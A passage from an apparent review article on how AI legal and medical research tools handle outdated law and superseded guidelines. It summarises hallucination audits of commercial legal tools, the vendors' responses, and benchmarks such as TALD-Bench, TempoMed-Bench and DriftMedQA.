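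A tool can also lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer. Lexis+ AI and Practical Law both had a rate of 17%, but Practical Law did not fully answer more than 60% of the questions. Among complete answers, the rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI and 46% for Practical Law.

### The vendors' replies

The first release covered only Lexis+ AI, Practical Law and GPT-4. According to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, a Thomson Reuters spokesperson said that Practical Law was not intended for researching primary law and that the researchers should have tested Westlaw's tool instead. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study* (2024) reported the same complaint from Greg Lambert, who oversees knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker. The researchers replied that they had asked for access to the Westlaw tool several times and that Thomson Reuters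 had refused. The company then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Practical Law.

The objection was partly fair, because a tool that searches only practice articles will often lack an answer. This explains much of Practical Law's rate of incomplete answers, but it does not excuse the answers that contradicted the articles they cited.

Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, responded to the new results on a Thomson Reuters blog. He wrote that internal tests on hundreds of real research questions had found about 90% accuracy. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn also suggested that the audit included types of question that customers rarely ask. The post does not include the tests' questions or grading rules, so outsiders cannot compare the two results.

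Error rates depend on the mix of questions, and Magesh and colleagues say they chose hard ones and did not try to estimate the error rate in everyday use. But unusual questions do not explain Westlaw's result well. Its hallucination rate rises from 33% to 37% without the questions with false premises and those about simple facts of a case, the two types that seem furthest from ordinary research. On 20 questions about well-established rules, such as the four factors of fair use in copyright law, Westlaw hallucinated nine times, GPT-4 once and Lexis+ AI never.

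LexisNexis said that the researchers had not contacted it and that its own data suggested a much lower rate. Its product chief, Jeff Pfeifer, told Law360, which LexisNexis owns, that users can follow the linked citations and that a missing link means the company could not validate the citation. His reply addresses whether a cited source exists, but the links in the *Casey* and *Arturo D.* answers worked. LexisNexis also advertised the first results in a release titled *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, because its tool had been accurate more than three times as often as Practical Law.

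In a later post, *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Dahn writes that customers may worry at least as much about real cases that are wrong for the question as about invented ones. He also acknowledges that when an answer is entirely wrong, reading the cited sources does not always reveal it. He recommends ordinary research practice, including checking KeyCite flags and the notes attached to statutes. That would help with a citation to an overruled case, but less with the *Reynolds* citation, which had a positive status symbol, or with a claim that has no citation. In those cases, a lawyer would have to research the point independently, which takes up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

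### Newer products and a later audit

These error rates are out of date. LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI soon after the tests. According to Vaquill AI's *Lexis+ AI vs Westlaw AI*, a comparison by a competing vendor, LexisNexis replaced the product with Lexis+ with Protégé in February 2026, and Thomson Reuters now sells CoCounsel Legal. The underlying models have also changed. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* rightly calls it foolish to judge today's tools by the 2024 figures, but the grading method and examples are still useful because they show what to test for.

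Newer tools can still produce faulty work. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). A single brief doesn't show how often such errors occur.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) is a more recent audit of answers from July 2025. Vals AI, a benchmarking company that has at least one of the tested vendors as a customer, put 200 questions on US law to ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. A group of lawyers answered the same questions without AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The audit did not include the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider pointed out in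 *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, so the results don't cover the successors of the products in the Stanford audit.

Vals AI does not count errors of time, place or standing separately. Half of each score depends on accuracy, 40% on the authority of the sources and 10% on presentation. For authority, an answer can get two points out of three even if it cites amended or superseded law, a court in a non-binding jurisdiction or a bill that never passed. The same grade also covers sources that are merely weaker than the best ones. An answer that is otherwise perfect but cites a superseded statute would score 87%. If the old statute also led to the wrong conclusion, the answer would lose its accuracy points and score at most 37%. Outdated law therefore lowers the score mainly when it changes the result. The rubric is also unclear about how to grade outdated law, because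 elsewhere it defines a valid source as one that remains good law.

Each prompt told the tool where to search, for example in California's primary law, which made it less likely that the tool would cite law from the wrong jurisdiction. Two prompts named the wrong jurisdiction by accident. On one of them, which Vals AI dropped from the scores, three of the four products and the lawyers noticed the mistake and applied the right law.

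Another question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer was three as of March 2025, with a note that Colorado's law would end on 1 July. By the time Vals AI collected the answers, only two states still had the requirement. ChatGPT named those two but cited an article instead of the statutes. None of the specialist tools found all three states or mentioned Colorado's repeal. ChatGPT scored higher than the specialist tools on authority in only one category, questions that needed the latest information, probably because it searched the open web.

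## Do models apply the law that was in force at the time of the facts?

The audits of legal research tools combine every kind of mistake into one hallucination rate. To measure how often a model picks the wrong version of a law, researchers need questions whose answers depend on the version. Some must involve amendments made after the model's training cutoff, to detect when it applies outdated law. Others must involve older law, to detect when it wrongly favors a newer version.

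### German questions on both sides of an amendment

Prior and colleagues, whose benchmark includes the tenant's email, wrote questions for both errors on six German statutes, including the Civil Code and the Income Tax Act. Germany has no official machine-readable database of earlier versions of its statutes, so the team took the texts and their dates from buzer.de, a private website. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview compared successive versions of a section for changes of substance and wrote a case with an answer. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer checked 697 of these cases and their answers and kept 312. They rejected those that contained legal errors, relied on a purely editorial amendment, or had the same result under both versions.

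- In 115 *post-cutoff* questions, both the amendment and the facts come after 1 November 2024, when the tested models' training data had ended.
- In 113 *pre-amendment* questions, an older version of one section governs.
- In 84 *multi-provision* questions, the answer combines several sections, at least one of them in an older version.

In one multi-provision question, an auditor negligently approves faulty accounts in March 2020 and the company loses €1.2 million. The Commercial Code capped the auditor's liability at €1 million at the time, so the company cannot recover the full loss, although it could under the current cap of €1.5 million.

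The case of the driver whose blood a police officer ordered tested in March 2017 is from the pre-amendment set. The question includes the date of the stop and the fact that a judge was available, but not that section 81a changed five months later, so the model has to infer that the date matters.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded each answer from 0 to 1 on four criteria: the outcome, the reasoning, the legal basis (whether the answer finds the right provisions) and the version of those provisions. An answer might quote today's section 81a, find its exception for drink-driving and conclude that the officer acted lawfully. It could do well on legal basis because it names the right section, but it should fail on version and outcome. Citation F1, which ignores versions, would give it credit for the section.

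Each model answered from memory, with web search, and with two retrieval systems that search only the law in force on the relevant date. The table shows the percentage of answers with a full score for outcome and, after the slash, for version.

| Model | Questions | Memory | Web search | Date filter, text search | Date filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Post-cutoff | 40 / 14 | 47 / 17 | 83 / 75 | 83 / 73 |
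| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Post-cutoff | 24 / 5 | 63 / 56 | 87 / 70 | 83 / 71 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Pre-amendment | 50 / 35 | 47 / 45 | 73 / 56 | 73 / 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Pre-amendment | 35 / 15 | 64 / 63 | 79 / 73 | 81 / 68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Pre-amendment | 37 / 12 | 40 / 15 | 50 / 48 | 44 / 47 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Multi-provision | 43 / 18 | 39 / 31 | 57 / 40 | 62 / 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multi-provision | 26 / 10 | 64 / 58 | 74 / 52 | 79 / 67 |
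| DeepSeek V3.2 | Multi-provision | 27 / 10 | 30 / 11 | 39 / 30 | 45 / 32 |

The first row shows why the version needs a separate score. From memory, ChatGPT-5.1 got 46 of the 115 outcomes fully right but only 16 of the versions, so at least 30 answers reached the right result without a full score for version. None of the 115 had fully correct reasoning. Many of the questions can only be answered yes or no, as Prior and colleagues point out, so a guess is right about half the time. On these questions, a model that remembered the old rule perfectly and applied it correctly would get the outcome wrong. Most of the right outcomes must therefore have come from guesses or faulty reasoning.

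The results from memory probably make the models look worse than they are. The prompt told them to rely only on the legal texts provided and to return a fixed refusal if the information was insufficient, but this setting provided no texts. ChatGPT-5.1 never refused. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 pre-amendment questions and got the outcome right in 40 of the 88 it answered (45%). The grades in this setting are also less reliable. A legal expert who scored 192 of the answers mostly agreed with the AI judge, but agreed less on answers from memory or web search than on those with retrieval.

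### How the date filter works

Both retrieval systems find the applicable text in five steps:

1. A regular expression, which is a fixed pattern for matching text, extracts the as-of date from the question.
2. The system discards every version of a section that was not in force on that date.
3. The language model names the statute that applies.
4. The system retrieves the six passages whose meaning is closest to the question, or the model picks sections from the statute's table of contents.
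5. The model receives the full text of the chosen sections and writes its answer.

The two ways of choosing sections did about equally well on the post-cutoff questions, and Prior and colleagues infer that retrieving law from the right date matters more than the search method. They report that accuracy dropped substantially when they removed the date filter on a subset of the questions, but they give no figures. Without figures, the filter's effect is hard to separate from the effect of having statute text to read, which the models answering from memory lacked. For the post-cutoff questions, a database that held only current law would have supplied the right version without a filter. The filter should matter most for older facts, where the current text is the wrong version.

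*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) gives figures for this comparison from newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its 209 questions ask for a figure in the French tax code on a stated date. The standard rate of corporate tax, for example, was 33⅓% in 2018 and has been 25% since 2022, though the scored questions ask about more obscure figures. On average, the 11 models got 3.0% right from memory and 2.7% when they received the current text of the right article. With a search system that selects the version in force on the date in the question, they got 98.3% right.

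The two low scores are largely a result of how the team chose the questions. It dropped any question that a model had answered from memory in one of four attempts, and for all but one of the remaining questions, the current text does not contain the right figure. The high score is more informative, because it shows that a search system can find the right version without help and that models then read it correctly. But the search was fairly easy, because every question includes its date and 84% also include the article number. In the Thai version swap, using the current text lowered models' scores by 0.45 points out of 10 when the rule had changed, which is probably a better guide to the harm in whole cases.

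A model can fail even when it has the right date. DeepSeek V3.2 got about half of the German pre-amendment outcomes right with the text search and 44% with the table of contents. ChatGPT-5.2 refused 20 of the 84 multi-provision questions when it used the text search and three when it answered from memory, which suggests that the search often missed a section the model needed.

### Why web search helps less with older facts

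In the German test, web search raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's score on post-cutoff outcomes from 24% to 63%, but ChatGPT-5.1's only from 40% to 47%. The OpenAI and Anthropic models could either search or answer from memory. DeepSeek V3.2 had no search tool of its own and received short extracts from Google results.

To test for recency bias, Prior and colleagues split the pre-amendment and multi-provision questions by whether their facts fell before or after 30 October 2014, the midpoint of a range from 2005 to 2024. With web search, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on the later facts, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other settings, there was no statistically significant difference. Prior and colleagues suggest that search engines favour fresh content and so return the current version of a provision too often. Wording from 2008 may also be harder to find online than wording from 2018.

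Either way, this is better evidence about web search than about the models. The current text is wrong for some part of every question in both halves, so a model with a fixed preference for new law could do equally badly on both. The date filter removes the newer version before the model can choose it. A direct test would be to give a model both versions of section 81a and see which one it applies to the driver. Prior and colleagues call their evidence for recency bias mixed.

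Part of the problem may be how models word their search queries. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested search agents on a benchmark of Chinese law and counted the queries that mentioned a time. Four existing agents, all built on the same small language model, each wrote between 97 and 227 such queries. An agent they trained on questions from different amendment periods wrote 502 on the main test set.

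One case is an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004 in which an audio-recorded will conflicted with a notarized one. The Inheritance Law in force at the time gave the notarized will priority, a rule that the Civil Code of 2021 ended. The trained agent's statute search filtered by date and returned the old law, which led to the right answer. The systems it was compared with applied the Civil Code and reached the opposite result.

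A date filter works well when all the facts fall under the same law. When they don't, someone must first decide which event determines the applicable law. For example, two Chinese companies might sign a contract in 2019, and one of them might fail to deliver in 2022. Under the transition rules of China's Supreme People's Court, the Civil Code governs a dispute about performance after the Code took effect, even if the contract is older. A filter that used the date of signature would retrieve the wrong law.

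### Old and new civil law in China

Huang and colleagues included that decision in their test. China's Civil Code replaced nine statutes, including the Contract Law and the Marriage Law, on 1 January 2021. Their benchmark, TALD-Bench, consists of 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The courts cited the old statutes in half of these judgments and the Code in the other half. The team chose this even split, so it does not show how often the old law governs in practice.

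A model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and lists the provisions that apply. The score compares its list with the court's:

TALD score = (number of provisions that the model cites in the version the court applied) / (number of provisions that the model, the court or both cite)

If the court relied on three provisions of the old Contract Law, a model that cites two of them correctly, gives the third in its Civil Code version and adds an unrelated provision scores 2/4, or 0.5. A model that finds all three but cites their Civil Code versions scores zero.

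The team tested nine models in their reasoning modes or at high effort. Each of four runs used 100 new-law cases and 100 old-law cases, so the main results rest on at most 800 judgments. All nine models scored above 0.70 on new-law cases, with a high of 0.843 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and below 0.25 on old-law cases. GPT-5.4 scored highest on old law, at 0.237, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lowest, at 0.014, although it scored 0.820 on new law. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors were citations of the Civil Code where the court had applied an older statute. The reverse error made up at most 14% of any model's errors.

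This is much stronger evidence than the German test that models favor newer law, because the same models did well when the newer law was right. It also helps explain the older finding that web search and memory fail on historical facts, because a model can find the right area of law and still give the provision its current name.

### Do the models lack knowledge, or fail to use it?

Huang and colleagues looked for the cause in three places, beginning with the models' knowledge. In 50 questions, models had to say whether the text of a provision came from the Civil Code or the earlier statute. One provision from the earlier statute, for instance, lets the children of a deceased child inherit in that child's place. The Code extends this to the children of a deceased brother or sister. Models got between 88% and 100% right. In another 16 questions, they had to say which law governs under a stated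 condition, such as a dispute about events before the Code took effect. Every model got more than 80% right.

They then tested the effect of reasoning, which made surprisingly little difference for two of the models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.014 and 0.026 on old-law cases from low to maximum effort, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 0.131 and 0.146. GPT-5.4 improved from 0.021 without reasoning to 0.237 at high effort. Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model, fell from 0.292 to 0.020 when the team switched to its reasoning version. Its 0.292 was the highest old-law score of any setting without a hint, but there is no matching score on new-law cases, so the model may simply have cited older statutes more often.

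Finally, they added a weak hint that told the model to pay attention to the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity, but gave no rule for choosing a version. At high effort, this hint raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.237 to 0.416 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.135 to 0.474. Claude Opus 4.6 gained less, from 0.014 to 0.113 at maximum effort. A stronger hint that also stated the principle of non-retroactivity and its exceptions raised Claude's score to 0.156.

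With the weak hint, old-law scores were also more closely related to general reasoning ability. Their rank correlation with three public reasoning benchmarks rose from between 0.15 and 0.19 without the hint to between 0.47 and 0.70 with it. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order, and these figures come from only 10 to 13 model settings.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models have the knowledge and reasoning ability but do not use them, because the models settle on the newer law too early. As further evidence, they measured entropy, or how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words, in four open-weight models. The hints raised entropy in all four at points in the reasoning where the model mentioned a law or its dates. With the strong hint, Qwen3-30B's entropy rose from 0.315 to 0.462 and its score from 0.020 to 0.450. This fits the idea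 that the model reconsiders its choice, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that mentioning old law makes more words plausible at those points.

### What the hint and the labels leave open

The prompt without a hint asked which legal provisions should apply to the case and specified a format for the answer, but it did not mention time. A model could read it as a question about current law, in which case part of the gain from the hint would come from a clearer question. The low scores still matter, because a layperson with an old dispute would seldom mention retroactivity either. But they measure what models do without a reminder, which a developer can add in one line.

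More seriously, the team tested the hints only on old-law cases. A hint that just pushed models towards older statutes would also raise those scores, but it would lower scores on new-law cases, which the team did not measure. The strong hint comes close to such a push, because in it the team asked models to consider in particular whether the timing requires the old law. To show that hints improve judgement, the team would have to show that new-law scores do not fall.

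The evidence about what models know is also weaker than it looks, because telling two versions of a law apart with the text in view is easier than recalling which one applied on a given date. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested recall for a wider range of Chinese statutes. The table shows the accuracy of two models, with and without their reasoning mode.

| Question | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning |
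|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did this version take effect? | 79% | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| Which version was in force on this date? | 60% | 59% | 60% | 61% |
| Was this version in force on this date? | 67% | 91% | 64% | 93% |

No model in the study scored above 61% at naming the version in force. In about 85% of the errors on that task, averaged over models and settings, the model named the right statute but gave the wrong version label or none. When GPT-5.4 made this kind of error without reasoning, it left the label out 60% of the time, and under the test's rules a missing label means the original version. Some of these omissions may be formatting mistakes, but they still leave the reader unable to tell which version is meant, as does the bare citation "section 574b", which fits both the old and the new wording.

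The yes-or-no question in the last row suggests one reason reasoning helps so little on TALD-Bench. Reasoning raised both models' scores by more than 20 percentage points when the question itself was about a date. On TALD-Bench, where the prompt did not mention time, more reasoning effort seldom helped until a hint mentioned it. This supports the view that models often fail to consider which date counts. But the middle row shows that models also lack some of the knowledge they need, and reasoning does not fix that.

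Fan and colleagues found a similar limit when they prompted models to recite articles of three Chinese statutes as they read in a given year. Every model did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, close to the end of its training data, and worse on older and newer ones. A model that reproduces one period's law best will tend to apply outdated law to later facts and law not yet in force to earlier ones.

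TALD-Bench labels a case as old-law when the court cited old law, so if a judge applied the wrong version, a model that chose the right one would lose marks. Two legally trained members of the team checked about 1% of the judgments, but only for whether the program had extracted the text correctly. The exceptions to non-retroactivity make disagreement about which version applies likely in some cases, for example where it depends on whether the Code protects the parties' rights better. Still, judges' errors cannot explain most of the gap, because courts would have had to choose the wrong law in a large share of the old-law cases, and nearly always in the same direction.

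The score also does not measure how much harm the errors do. The Civil Code kept much of the content of the statutes it replaced, so a model that cites the Code may state the same rule under a new number. It then scores zero for that provision, even if the client would get the same advice. In the Thai experiment, amendments that changed only the wording did not reduce performance on average. Huang and colleagues did not separate cases in which only the citation had changed from those in which the rule had changed, so a score of 0.237 does not mean that three quarters of clients would get wrong advice.

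### Newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all their models that were included in the German test, and Prior and colleagues have no results for the successors. TALD-Bench covers some newer models, again with the prompt that leaves out time. The table gives some of the scores, with the older models first.

| Model and effort | Old-law cases | New-law cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.237 | 0.701 |
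| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | 0.014 | 0.820 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 0.124 | 0.788 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 0.410 | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 0.329 | 0.743 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 0.323 | 0.717 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, maximum | 0.125 | 0.727 |

Without any hint, the best newer models score much higher on old law than earlier versions did. Claude Opus rose from 0.014 in version 4.6 to 0.323 in version 5.5. But every newer model still scores lower on old law than on new law at every level of effort, and the smaller ones have improved less.

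The gains on old-law cases came with losses on new-law cases. Between no reasoning and medium effort, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.286 on old-law cases and lost 0.106 on new-law cases. Claude Opus 5.5 scores about 0.10 lower on new law than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Some of the progress therefore seems to come from citing old statutes more often, including in cases where the court did not, a side effect the hint experiment could have missed. The gains are still larger than the losses. Neither benchmark has tested the GPT-6 models or Claude Fable, so it is unclear whether the gap has closed for the most capable models.

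### Can models tell when a court has overruled a case?

A reader can learn that a court has overruled a decision only from a later decision. In its answer about *Arturo D.*, Lexis+ AI misread such a later decision. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested the skill of reading such decisions.

Prior and colleagues used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court decisions in which a majority had expressly overruled the earlier case. They left out decisions that later courts had only distinguished or limited, although lawyers meet those more often. Each model received the full text of the overruling opinion, typically about 17,600 words, so the study shows whether a model can find the overruling in a long document. Although they describe it as a test of recency bias, it does not show which case a model would rely on if left to choose.

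Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73% right and GPT-5 got 71% when asked which case or cases an opinion had overruled. An answer counted as correct only if it named all of them. *Payne v. Tennessee*, for example, overruled two earlier decisions, so an answer that named only one was wrong. Other wrong answers named a case that the opinion only discussed or never mentioned.

The researchers also named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. The right answer was always yes. GPT-5 said yes for 75% of the 236 pairs but no for 55 of them, even though it had been given the opinion. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes for only 42% and answered "unknown" for 131. An "unknown" gives a lawyer a reason to keep looking, but a false "no" suggests that an overruled precedent is still good law. When asked whether the earlier decision had overruled the later one, both models correctly said no every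 time, but they could have done so by comparing the years, without understanding the opinion.

Accuracy on the open question also depended on when the court wrote the overruling opinion.

| Year of the overruling opinion | Pairs | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810–1881 | 17 | 35% | 65% |
| 1882–1953 | 65 | 54% | 72% |
| 1954–2025 | 154 | 82% | 75% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to older legal language and mostly modern training data. The oldest group is small, and GPT-5's 35% there represents six correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same opinions, lost far less accuracy on the older ones, so old language alone does not explain GPT-5's decline. Both models are now more than a year old, and a current model may read these opinions better. The test does show that, in 2025, a model given the overruling decision could still fail to recognize the earlier case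 as overruled.

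## Do medical answers rest on superseded guidelines?

Superseded editions of medical guidelines remain in research archives and in the training data of language models. Most researchers who study how this affects medical answers compare a model's replies with the current edition, which tests what the model recalls. Far fewer have examined the documents that a system cites, where readers can mistake a superseded edition for a sound source.

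### One patient, two editions

The Korean Society for the Study of Obesity changed its definition of obesity between its 2022 and 2024 guidelines. The 2022 edition defined obesity in adults as a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 25 or more. The 2024 edition also requires a direct sign of excess body fat, such as a large waist. It adds a diagnosis of "clinical obesity" for people who have excess fat along with organ problems, metabolic problems or limited function, regardless of their BMI.

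*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes a question based on this change, about a 45-year-old woman with a BMI of 24.2, a waist of 87 cm, a fatty liver and blood sugar in the diabetic range. Under the 2022 edition she is not obese, because her BMI is below 25. The reference answer for 2024 is that she has clinical obesity.

Even this pair is open to some dispute. The 2024 text requires evidence of excess fat "in addition to BMI", which could mean that the BMI threshold still applies. The reference answer depends on reading "regardless of BMI" as removing that threshold.

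### Recalling the current edition and the old one

The question belongs to TempoMed-Bench, which Guan and colleagues built in five steps:

1. They collected 23,195 articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers, whose title or article type contained the word "guideline".
2. A language model kept the guidelines that professional societies had issued and looked for earlier editions by the same society on the same topic. After additions from PubMed's lists of similar articles, this gave 3,411 series of editions.
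3. Where the archive held every edition in a series, a model compared the newest with each older one and extracted the recommendations that had changed.
4. A second model rejected pairs that concerned different patients or decisions, or that showed no meaningful change. This left 721 pairs.
5. A model wrote a multiple-choice question for each pair. The options were the new advice, the old advice, two plausible but wrong alternatives and "I don't know".

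Every question includes the society and the year of the edition, so the model doesn't have to identify which date matters, as it had to in the Chinese civil cases. The questions also don't test whether the model can cite the edition.

Fourteen models answered the questions about the newest editions. The table shows how five of them divided their answers, in percent.

| Model | New advice | Old advice | Wrong alternative | "I don't know" | Invalid |
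|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 24.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 | 9.1 |

GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy of all 14 models, mainly because it often declined to answer. When it chose between the two editions, it picked the old one only 14% of the time, less often than any other model. Declining to answer is much safer for a patient than giving outdated advice, but a single accuracy score does not distinguish between them.

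Accuracy declined gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the end of a model's training data. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because newer guidance appears less often in the training texts. If so, a model can give outdated advice even when the new edition came out well before the model's cutoff.

They then changed only the year in each question, so that the old advice became the right answer. Accuracy on the old editions was only 25% to 54% of accuracy on the new ones. The researchers suspect that training makes models forget older guidance, but the wording of the questions could also explain part of the drop. In a sample question about radiotherapy safety checklists, the new advice is the longest and most thorough option, while the old advice is to use a "basic" checklist. A model that always chose the most modern-looking option would do well on the new edition and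 badly on the old one without knowing either.

A third experiment tested consistency over time, using guidelines with exactly two editions. For each year from 2000 to 2026, the team checked whether a model agreed with each recommendation. Ideally, it would accept the old advice until the new edition appeared and then switch. GPT-5 did this for two of the 55 pairs of old and new advice (3.6%) and GPT-4.1 for one (1.8%). Three smaller models never did. In 78% of cases, GPT-5's answers fitted none of the patterns the team had defined.

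That is a poor result, but the standard is also harsh. All 54 of a model's answers have to fit the expected pattern, which includes accepting the old recommendation even for years before it existed. If the first edition dates from 2015, a model that correctly rejects its advice for 2003 breaks the pattern.

### What agentic retrieval repaired

In agentic retrieval, the model decides what to search for and which tools to use. Guan and colleagues tried ToolUniverse, which is a collection of biomedical search tools, and Biomni, which is a research agent. The table gives accuracy in percent.

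| Model | Tools | New edition | Old edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6 | 43.6 |

The scores without tools are higher than in the first table, probably because this comparison leaves out invalid and "I don't know" answers. Only GPT-5 with ToolUniverse improved much, and it still got nearly half of the questions about old editions wrong.

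A model was asked for the follow-up schedule in a Spanish guideline on a rare stomach and bowel tumour. It found the right guideline but still answered wrongly. Guan and colleagues attribute the error to conflicting documents from a web search. The published record of the search suggests a simpler cause. The tool returned only the guideline's abstract, which doesn't contain the schedule.

### Endorsing both versions

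A model may also accept both old and new advice. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* with a benchmark called DriftMedQA. They took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines that were current in February 2025 and wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each, for instance by changing a drug, a threshold or an age limit.

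A language model then placed every recommendation in 11 patient scenarios, one neutral and ten with an added factor such as the patient's self-diagnosis. With two versions of each recommendation, this gave 4,290 scenarios. Seven models had to endorse or reject the advice, and the team calculated three scores:

- Endorsement = share of the scenarios with current advice in which the model endorsed it.
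- Rejection = share of the scenarios with outdated advice in which the model rejected it.
- Conflict ratio = (pairs in which the model endorsed both versions) / (pairs in which it endorsed at least one).

GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 40% of the outdated advice, so it must have endorsed both versions in at least half of the pairs. Its average of 65% was the highest of the seven models, though a model that endorsed everything would average 50%.

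Ministral-8B, a small model, rejected 80% of the outdated advice and had the lowest conflict ratio, 0.34, but it seems to have rejected advice more often in general. Its average was below those of the top three models, the lowest of which was 60%, so it can have endorsed at most about 40% of the current advice.

The outdated versions are also invented, and medical societies may never have recommended them. A model that endorsed one may therefore have accepted a plausible error rather than recalled an old guideline. DriftMedQA measures how easily models agree with wrong advice, which matters when users repeat old advice in their questions, but it provides little evidence of how often models bring up old advice themselves.

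Wu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first retrieved text from a store of the 195 current recommendations. The second, direct preference optimization, trained models to favour current advice over the outdated version. Retrieval increased endorsement of current advice in every model they tried it on, but it made Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B worse at rejecting outdated advice. Llama's conflict ratio was 0.45 with neither remedy, 0.70 with retrieval alone, 0.43 with preference optimization alone, and 0.26 with both.

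The team trained the models on the same 195 pairs used in the test until the models had memorized all of them. The gains show that a model can apply a memorized recommendation to a new patient, but not that the training would help it with the next edition of a guideline.

### When a review reverses its verdict

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, used real changes in the reviews of Cochrane, an international organization that reviews all the studies on a medical question and updates many of its reviews. They made MedRevQA, a set of 16,501 questions, from the abstracts of reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. The answer to each question is "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

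Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of these questions more than once, and its verdict changed on 512 of them, a third. Those 512 questions form MedChangeQA. In 2011, for example, reviewers had too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, they had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only a little.

Eight models answering from memory gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of cases. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts would produce the outdated one a third of the time, so these figures are mostly evidence that the models did poorly on the questions. Vladika and colleagues interpret them as consistent reliance on outdated knowledge, but Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 matched the new verdicts better than the old ones.

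The team's analysis of training data is more persuasive. OLMo 2's training texts are public, and the titles of older reviews appear in them more often than those of newer ones. Adding the first PubMed search result to the prompt raised the models' F1 scores by 3 to 16 points, even though that result was not necessarily the latest review.

Recalled advice can turn into a misleading citation, as in one answer about whether probiotics reduce the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, in very premature or very small babies. Mistral 24B answered yes and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. That review exists and strongly supports the answer, but the citation fails on scope because in 2023 Cochrane's reviewers judged the evidence too uncertain and called for large new trials.

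Such errors are visible more often when a model names its sources. Mistral mentioned Cochrane in 783 of its 16,501 answers, while GPT-4o mentioned it in two.

### Giving the model the new text

In *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025) designed a test using five cases of chronic hepatitis B, a viral liver infection. They based the cases on changes between the 2015 and 2024 World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines, so the two editions give different recommendations for every case.

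| Patient | 2015 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Girl of 14 with significant liver scarring but no cirrhosis | Treatment only for adults with cirrhosis | Treat |
| Man of 36 with a viral load of 3,000 IU/mL and a raised liver enzyme | Treat above 20,000 IU/mL | Treat above 2,000 IU/mL |
| Pregnant woman where tests for viral load and for a related marker are unavailable | No recommendation | Preventive tenofovir may be considered |
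| Man of 46 with osteoporosis and weak kidneys | Entecavir, or less tenofovir | Entecavir or tenofovir alafenamide |
| Woman of 52 without access to a laboratory test for viral load | No recommended alternative | A rapid test at the point of care may be used |

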